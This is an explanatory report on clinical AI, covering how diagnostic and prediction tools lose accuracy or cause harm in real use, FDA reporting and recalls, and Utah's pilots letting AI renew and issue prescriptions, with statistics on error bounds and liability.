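Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, meaning that a person accepts the risk of a decision and answers for it. Both physicians expect AI to keep improving at diagnosis, and Rodman helped lead the AMIE clinic study. They write that someone has to decide which risks a particular patient should take, and that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine" (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026)).

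Suppose the woman with the three-week cough has a small spot on her lung that is probably harmless. A biopsy might catch a cancer early, or it might collapse her lung for nothing. She could also wait three months and have another scan. The right choice depends on how she feels about surgery and uncertainty, and on who would look after her husband if she were in hospital, so there is no single correct answer to use in the formula for hybrid accuracy.

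The argument from accountability mixes two claims. The first is that doctors make better decisions when they will have to face the patient afterwards. Researchers could test this by comparing plans from doctors who will see the patient again with plans from doctors who won't. The second is that a person ought to answer for such decisions even if a machine would make them equally well. No trial can settle this, and people who agree with it may still disagree about whether that person has to be the doctor in the room or could be someone who runs the service.

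In the same month as the *JAMA* article, the American Medical Association (AMA) published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which lists five physician responsibilities that the AMA expects to last: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, overseeing the use of technology, and training the next generation. The AMA says it does not aim to preserve every task that physicians do today, and it wants physicians to help decide which tasks technology can safely support.

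The association's chief executive, John Whyte, was less flexible in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). He said that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people today probably would not, but patients' trust is not evidence of what is safest for them. The framework has no data on this either, and the association represents people whose work is at stake, just as the Khoslas have money in the alternative.

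In his book, Wachter predicts that AI-aided physicians will provide the highest tier of care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". If the *JAMA* article is right that AI alone is more accurate, patients in the highest tier would be paying for a doctor's company and judgment and accepting a few more errors in exchange. Many would think that a fair trade, but they should know they are making it, so a clinic that offers a doctor with AI as the safer choice ought to have evidence that it is.

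## How AI tools cause harm in use, and how it is found

Some harms from AI tools appear only in use, so a clinic cannot judge a tool's safety from its maker's tests alone. An AI scribe can leave a symptom out of a note, and automation bias can lead a doctor to accept wrong advice. Software can also lose accuracy at a new hospital, raise too many false alarms, miss more disease in some groups of patients than in others, and weaken the skills of the doctors who rely on it.

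### Accuracy at a new hospital

An imaging model learns whatever distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones in its training data, including features unrelated to the disease. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine only for patients too ill to leave their beds. A model trained there may learn to associate the portable machine's images with illness, and will then do badly at a hospital that uses such machines for everyone. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* reports that the problem inflated estimates of accuracy by up to 20% on average in experiments on 13 datasets, including X-rays, heart tracings and discharge summaries.

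Models also lose accuracy when they are used at a new hospital with different scanners or sicker patients. Mousa puts the drop for imaging models at up to 20 percentage points, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) mentions deficits as high as 24%. These are worst cases, and a meta-analysis of FDA-authorised software that looks for pulmonary embolism found smaller drops. Sensitivity fell from 91% in internal tests to 89% on outside data, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the software correctly clears, fell from 94% to 88%.

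Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) cite that meta-analysis and report a larger fall in sensitivity in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*. They tested two programs from the company Aidoc at 17 facilities of an American university health system. One program examined 30,678 scans ordered to look for a clot. It caught 86.8% of clots, compared with 94.9% in the test its maker submitted to the FDA. The other examined 37,191 scans ordered for other reasons and caught 73.5% of clots, compared with 89.7% in the maker's test.

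The programs missed more clots than in the FDA tests but also raised fewer false alarms. Specificity was 99.1% for the first program, up from 94.0%, and 99.8% for the second, up from 90.1%. A setting that flags only the clearer cases would produce this pattern. A different mix of patients could also explain some of the lost sensitivity, since the first program caught 99.3% of the largest clots but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches of the lung arteries. Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that the facilities ran the version the FDA had cleared. They also treated the radiologist's report as correct, so a program that spotted a clot the radiologist had missed would count as wrong.

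Whatever the cause, the software did worst on the small clots that radiologists also tend to miss and most need help finding.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known case of an AI tool losing accuracy in use is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. In a test published in 2021, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

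Part of the problem may have been that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed the known flaws and let each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran unseen in the background. The main measure was the chance that a model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The new version reached 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system,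 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors had ordered tests or antibiotics for sepsis.

Differences between sites remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more cases. The model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the comparison left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

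Wong and colleagues measured accuracy, not deaths, so their results do not show that the better model saves lives. In August 2025, 95 health organisations used this new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Too many false alarms

Even the new sepsis model's alerts are usually wrong. At the setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Because the model scores every patient every 15 minutes, staff would see 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

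Alerts for a rare condition are mostly wrong, as with the lung cancer software that was right only once in 12 flags. If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, then

share of alerts that are right = (*p* × sensitivity) / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

For the lung cancer software, *p* was 1% and sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, so the share of alerts that are right is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or one in 12. Even if the software caught every cancer, ten of every 11 alerts would still be wrong. Raising the specificity to 99% would make nearly half of the alerts right.

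Because Aidoc's second program was highly specific, about four in five of its flags were right, even though only 1.2% of the scans it examined contained a clot. But it missed 121 of the 457 clots. Anyone who sets the alert threshold has to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and the right balance depends on how dangerous the disease is and what staff must do to check an alert.

False alarms harm patients directly when they lead to unnecessary scans, biopsies or drugs. They also cause alert fatigue. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the number of alerts grew, and in which doctors responded less to the software's marks in later colonoscopies than in earlier ones.

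### Unequal accuracy between groups of patients

Software can miss more disease in some groups of patients because its training data contain few examples from them. Developers can also choose a poor stand-in for what they want to predict. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a program that used past spending to measure how much care people needed. Spending depends on access to care as well as on illness, and the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Measuring devices can introduce errors too. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, and a model that uses their readings will have the same error.

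Mansuri and colleagues measured such gaps for the first clot program. It caught 88.5% of clots in White patients, 85.9% in Black patients and 83.6% in Hispanic patients. At these rates, the program misses 26 more clots per 1,000 Black patients with a clot than per 1,000 such White patients. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals puts the gap between Black and White patients anywhere from almost nothing to five percentage points. The interval for Hispanic patients, 76.3% to 89.3%, is too wide to show whether the program does worse for them.

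Differences between care settings were larger. Among patients aged 40 to 65, the program caught 86.3% of clots in emergency departments and 77.1% in outpatients. The type of clot may explain some of this gap, because outpatients more often have old clots and the program caught only 65.3% of clots that were not recent. Developers could address this by training the software on more old clots.

A single hospital would struggle to detect a gap like the one between Black and White patients. Confirming a difference of 2.6 points would take about 2,600 patients with clots in each group, by the formula used to plan trials. There were 3,279 clots across all 17 facilities in two years.

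Gaps between patient groups are not inevitable. Wong and colleagues checked the new sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group. But buyers often cannot tell whether a developer has checked for gaps. Of the public summaries for the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 43.5% gave the sex of the test patients and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

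### Do doctors lose skills?

The main evidence that AI can weaken doctors' skills comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

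A plausible explanation is that doctors search less actively once they expect software to mark growths. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI assistance.

The Polish study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a fall in detection, but with only three months of data from each period, it is hard to tell a loss of skill from ordinary variation.

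A separate Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, their final rate was no different from their first. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged.

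The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds (interval 0.53 to 0.89). For experienced doctors in Norway, the equivalent ratio for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A true ratio of about 0.8 would fit both. Pedersen and colleagues also measured the Norwegians' skill after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, so any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

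Lost skill harms patients when the software is absent or wrong. A colonoscopy centre that always uses AI might find more adenomas overall even if its doctors had become worse at finding them unaided, but those doctors would also be less likely to spot the growths that the software misses.

Some skills also stop being needed. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth in Cleveland, recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery (Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

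Chehade's example is a good reason not to preserve every skill for its own sake. But the technology took years to catch up, and during that time some patients still needed a surgeon who could do the older operation. Colonoscopy centres could have doctors do some procedures without AI to maintain their skill and check whether it is declining.

### Reports and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

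In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues found 943 MAUDE reports about AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, mainly a system that identifies microbes and a blood sugar monitor. No report included the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports recorded deaths, but the person reporting did not think the device was to blame in either case.

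The database was built for devices that break, and its categories are death, injury and malfunction. Software that misses more clots at a new hospital, or in one group of patients, may be working as its maker designed it. Individual doctors are also unlikely to notice such a pattern. If software clears the chest X-ray of the woman with the three-week cough, and a year later she learns that she has lung cancer, her doctor may not know that software read the X-ray. Even a doctor who knew could not tell from one missed cancer whether the software misses too many.

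Reports cannot give a rate of harm either. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 16% of 266 reports on AI devices described actual harm to a patient, but nobody knows how many times doctors used those devices. Ten reports would be more alarming if they came from a thousand uses than from a million.

Recalls, in which a company withdraws a device or corrects a fault, are a firmer sign of trouble. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Recalls affected 7.2% of devices with no information about clinical studies and 2.6% of those with a study. After adjustment for other features, devices without that information had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the data were also compatible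 with no difference.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that regulators publish in 18 European countries. They found no reports on 826 of the 903 devices, yet companies had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices. Reports were still somewhat informative, since companies recalled 27% of the devices that had one and 2.7% of those that had none. The researchers matched reports to devices by name and may have missed some. Even so, the lack of a report is weak evidence that a device is safe, because it could also mean that few hospitals use the device or that nobody is checking its results.

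### Monitoring after release

The better way to find harm is to keep measuring a tool's results after hospitals start using it, but few companies publish plans to do so. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-authorised AI tools had plans for monitoring after release. Having a plan also doesn't mean that a tool has monitoring results yet.

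Evidence about patients' health is even scarcer. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 to a registered trial, 12 to posted results and three to a trial that measured patient outcomes. They found the trials mainly through links in FDA documents, so they may have missed studies that began after clearance. They also note that the FDA does some monitoring that it does not publish. Doctors and patients cannot use those unpublished results to choose between tools.

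A tool that was accurate when a hospital bought it may become less accurate as patients, scanners, treatments or the software itself change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a model used across the Veterans Health Administration, the American health service for former soldiers, whose alerts were correct less often as time passed. They also cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received a software update. A hospital that tested the old version would need to test the new one.

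In the European Union, updating a model can trigger a new assessment, so manufacturers often sell a fixed model that becomes less accurate over time, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The FDA lets companies submit a plan for future changes and then make them without a new application, but only 28 of the 168 AI devices it authorised in 2024 came with such a plan. The EU proposes to allow the same for medical devices.

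Hospitals can do some of the checking themselves. Mansuri and colleagues used a language model to extract the radiologist's conclusion from each of more than 60,000 reports, and it agreed with experts 97% of the time. Hospitals could routinely compare those conclusions with the software's flags, at least while radiologists still read every scan.

Reviewers can also read patients' records to see what happened after the software gave its advice. In 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model, reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and in 67 of those the harmful advice reached the final record. In another 118 consultations, the model's advice fully removed an existing risk. This takes many hours of experts' time, but it lets reviewers count the errors a tool prevents as well as those it causes.

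## Care given by AI without a clinician deciding each case

When no clinician decides a patient's case, someone has to check for mistakes, and someone has to be responsible for those that reach patients. Companies in Europe can already sell software that reports normal X-rays on its own, and in 2026 Utah began allowing AI to prescribe.

State and federal laws do not technically allow a program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules while a company tests a product, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

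### Refills and acne treatment in Utah

Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. A patient pays $4, proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks her recent prescriptions in Surescripts, a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, and asks her about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. If it finds no problem, it sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the request to a doctor. The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

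The service covers about 190 medicines, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Later accounts describe these checks differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies the 250 and 1,000 patient counts to each group of medicines, which would mean far more checking, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second stage in which the company samples only 10% of cases.

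Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions in October 2026, for $4.99 a month. Its AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. The service therefore changes from augmentation to automation after its first 100 prescriptions.

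Nolla's software makes the harder decision because it must diagnose the patient's skin condition, whereas Doctronic's starts from a drug that a clinician has already chosen. But the wrong acne cream seldom does serious harm, while Doctronic's original list of drugs included blood thinners, which can cause a fatal bleed in a patient who should have stopped taking them. Nolla launched too recently to have much to report, so the results so far come from Doctronic.

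### Nine months of refills

In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate.

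The 97% agreement rate overstates the AI's performance. The second doctor apparently saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem and the AI failed to discover it, the reviewer could have approved the renewal too. The doctors worked for Doctronic, but Utah has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the data independently. Their review was still under way in November.

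Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients waiting for a safe renewal, but it would make the earlier agreement rates a poor guide to the tuned version.

Nonalgorithmic reports less impressive figures up to September, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. It is unclear how this fits with the earlier 72%. Many requests may have ended before the AI reached a recommendation, for instance because the drug was not on the list. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed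 renewals.

Doctronic says it knows of no adverse events. But seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal before it went out, so most of this record comes from AI and doctors working together. It provides little evidence of what would have happened to those 13 patients if the AI had worked alone.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state refused. The board had learned of the pilot only after the state signed the agreement. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press, "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now." He often finds that patients' circumstances have changed when he sees them after six months.

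The main technical complaint is that the AI has too little information about the patient. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public documents to show that it can read laboratory results or doctors' notes. The state's AI office conceded in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that such records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have, but replied that many ordinary refills are given with no more information. In a busy practice, a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone.

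That comparison is fair but incomplete. The office itself pointed out that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and a commentator in Drug Topics (2026) noted that a pharmacist can also take the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood pressure drug. The office decided not to make records compulsory, but it recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share them or accept a free video consultation, and write down the reason when patients decline.

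The office also had some doubts about the drug list. Its memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but proposes removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and requiring a recent blood test before the AI renews chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The office also proposed screening questions and regular doctors' visits for patients on blood thinners.

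### What a run without errors can prove

Suppose doctors review *n* of an AI's decisions and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare mistake may simply not have come up yet. If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that the data have not ruled out, with 95% confidence:

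upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up.

| Cases reviewed, no serious error | Upper bound | Stage in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic's doctors stop approving renewals in advance |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla moves to a weekly sample |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Doctronic moves to a monthly sample |

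After 100 clean cases, Nolla's AI could still be making a serious error in three of every 100 prescriptions. At that rate, 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a bad prescription before any doctor looked at it. Such a high rate is unlikely because the AI prescribes from a short list of mild skin treatments, not because of the 100 clean cases.

One serious error in 500 cases raises the upper bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%. The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles, because 500 reviews then provide only as much evidence as 250 with perfect detection.

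The Utah pilots compare the AI with the doctor who reviews it and do not measure how often doctors themselves make errors, so they cannot directly show how many cases are needed to establish that the AI matches a doctor. If doctors make a serious error in one renewal in 500, or 0.2%, the AI would need 3/0.002, or 1,500, consecutive renewals without one to show that it is no worse. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so at that pace it would need nearly two years. The agreement runs for one year, with a single extension of up to another year.

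Even that test is strange, because an AI exactly as good as the doctors would probably fail it. In 1,500 cases it would make three serious errors on average, with only a 5% chance of making none. A non-inferiority trial would be fairer. To rule out an error rate twice the doctors', with an 80% chance of success when the two are really equal, the trial would need about 7,800 renewals by AI and 7,800 by doctors. It would also need a way to find errors that does not depend on the AI's own account of the patient.

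Checking a small sample of cases is a slow way to detect a change in the error rate, as with X-rays that no radiologist reads. If Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and a doctor checked 50 of them, a serious error rate of one in 500 would mean that an error appeared in the sample only once every ten weeks on average. The company could update its software several times in those ten weeks, and the checks would have to start over after each update. Michelle Mello, who teaches law and health policy at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

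*Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US* (Ostertag, 2025) reports that Nolla treated more than 50,000 patients in six months in Norway, where the company began. The figure is evidence of demand, but it does not establish that software decided any case alone. At that rate, about 275 patients a day, Nolla would reach its 500th Utah prescription within two days, when the first patients would have barely begun treatment. Utah could avoid this by requiring a minimum time at each stage as well as a minimum number of patients, so that doctors could see how patients fared.

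### Who must prove safety, and who pays for harm

When a doctor renews the wrong drug, the patient can complain to a licensing board or sue someone whose insurer will pay. For its refill pilot, Utah agreed not to discipline the doctor whose name goes on the prescription, so long as she relied on the AI and did not deal with the patient herself. Patients kept their right to sue. Doctronic, the company that supplies the AI, carries malpractice insurance, but its terms of service said it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so her cap would be $200.

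In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. At the end of August, a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article still listed a cap on damages among the terms. For Nolla, the state settled the question of liability in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company's terms from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from what its AI produces.

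These are contracts with single companies, but several groups have proposed general rules. Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will do better than a doctor who uses it, but both want the state to license it. In a *JAMA* article with Alon Bergman, they called the FDA's system for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems", according to Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026). The FDA usually judges a product for a stated use, but a language model can answer almost any medical question, and its answers can change with each update.

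A licence like a doctor's would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the AI to practise. A new doctor has to pass examinations and work under supervision before practising alone, and a board can later withdraw the licence. But malpractice law and insurance determine who pays when a doctor harms a patient, so a licence for AI would need a separate rule on who is liable for harm the AI causes.

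The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill under which a state would license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI, with no human supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September 2026 version. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and earn a full one when its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state failed to decide on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company would get it automatically on its own sworn statement.

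The company would owe patients the duties of a provider. The doctor it named as medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's output. The bill would also cap damages for pain and similar losses against companies in its testing programme. Regulators would need the agreement of two-thirds of an advisory board chosen by the governor to materially restrict what the AI may do.

There is a serious argument for the 90-day default, because regulators are blamed for approving harmful products but not for leaving patients without care when they are slow. Doctors' boards have also restricted competitors before, including nurse practitioners. But 90 days is short for this work. Utah's volunteer reviewers were still checking Doctronic's figures ten months after the pilot began, and a state with fewer resources could miss the deadline without reviewing the evidence. Legislators in Idaho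 and Iowa considered earlier versions of the bill in 2026 but did not pass them.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is weighing whether AI devices need a new framework. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper explores assessing generative AI devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Manufacturers would still have to supply the evidence. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring requirements disproportionate to a product's risk. Whatever the FDA chooses, it regulates only software that counts as a medical device, and it decides what companies may sell but not what they owe injured patients.

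The AMA's main concern is who pays when an AI product injures a patient. In November 2026 it called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability if they used the product as intended. It wants the manufacturer or vendor to pay, along with any hospital or insurer that required doctors to use the product. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A framework it published in October would authorize AI for one clinical task at a time, based on evidence and continued performance, whereas the Cicero bill would license AI as a provider.

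The AMA is protecting its members, but its reasoning fits automated care well. Liability works best when it falls on whoever could have prevented the harm, and a doctor who never saw the case could not have prevented it. Developers have sometimes avoided liability by arguing that the doctor was responsible. In an Alabama wrongful death case over software that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final decisions to doctors. A company whose AI prescribes without a doctor does not have that defense.

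The demand for insurance also matters because a patient with a good case against a bankrupt company may recover nothing. Babylon Health, for example, collapsed two years after going public.

### Wider access or a lower tier

Doctronic and its supporters argue that without an AI refill, patients would often get no refill. According to the state's memorandum, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and national estimates run from about 10% to 25%. Doctronic told the state in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

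Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, attributes about 30% of that problem to friction in getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths, but the friction he describes includes being unable to afford the drug, and a $4 renewal does not make the drug cheaper. People who skip their medicines also differ from those who take them in other ways that affect their health, so better access would not prevent every death in the estimate.

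Doctronic also cannot reach the people with the least care, because it renews only what a clinician has already prescribed. It can help a patient whose doctor has retired or who cannot get an appointment, but not one with undiagnosed high blood pressure who has never seen a doctor. An AI that diagnoses and starts treatment could help the second patient. Nolla's AI does this for acne, but the evidence for AI working alone on more dangerous conditions comes mostly from written cases and supervised tests.

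Critics fear that poorer patients will get AI because they cannot get a doctor, which is what Wachter means by "economy class". Some details of the refill pilot support this concern. Doctronic charges $4 for an AI renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, a difference that matters most to people with little money. Patients without a regular doctor are the least likely to have recent records, so the AI is likely to have little information about the people it is supposed to help most. The state also excused Doctronic from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available, which leaves the next doctor with less information.

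But without the AI, many of these patients would get a hurried refill from a stranger or run out of pills, rather than see an attentive family doctor. If the AI is at least as safe as those alternatives, refusing it in the name of equality would leave them worse off. The concern about equality is stronger if cheap automated care replaces clinicians who are there now. An insurer might pay for the $4 renewal and stop paying for the visit at which a doctor would have noticed that the patient was losing weight. The American College of Physicians similarly notes that refills can be a chance to spot a worsening illness.

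An AI service may give care to people who have no doctor or replace visits to one, depending on who uses it. Video visits for coughs and colds mostly did not replace other visits, so new users of an AI service may not be switching from a clinic. In its report on the pilot's first three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's AI office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet and planned to study effects on particular groups of patients later. The office could start by recording whether each patient had a doctor when they first used the AI and whether they had seen one a year later.
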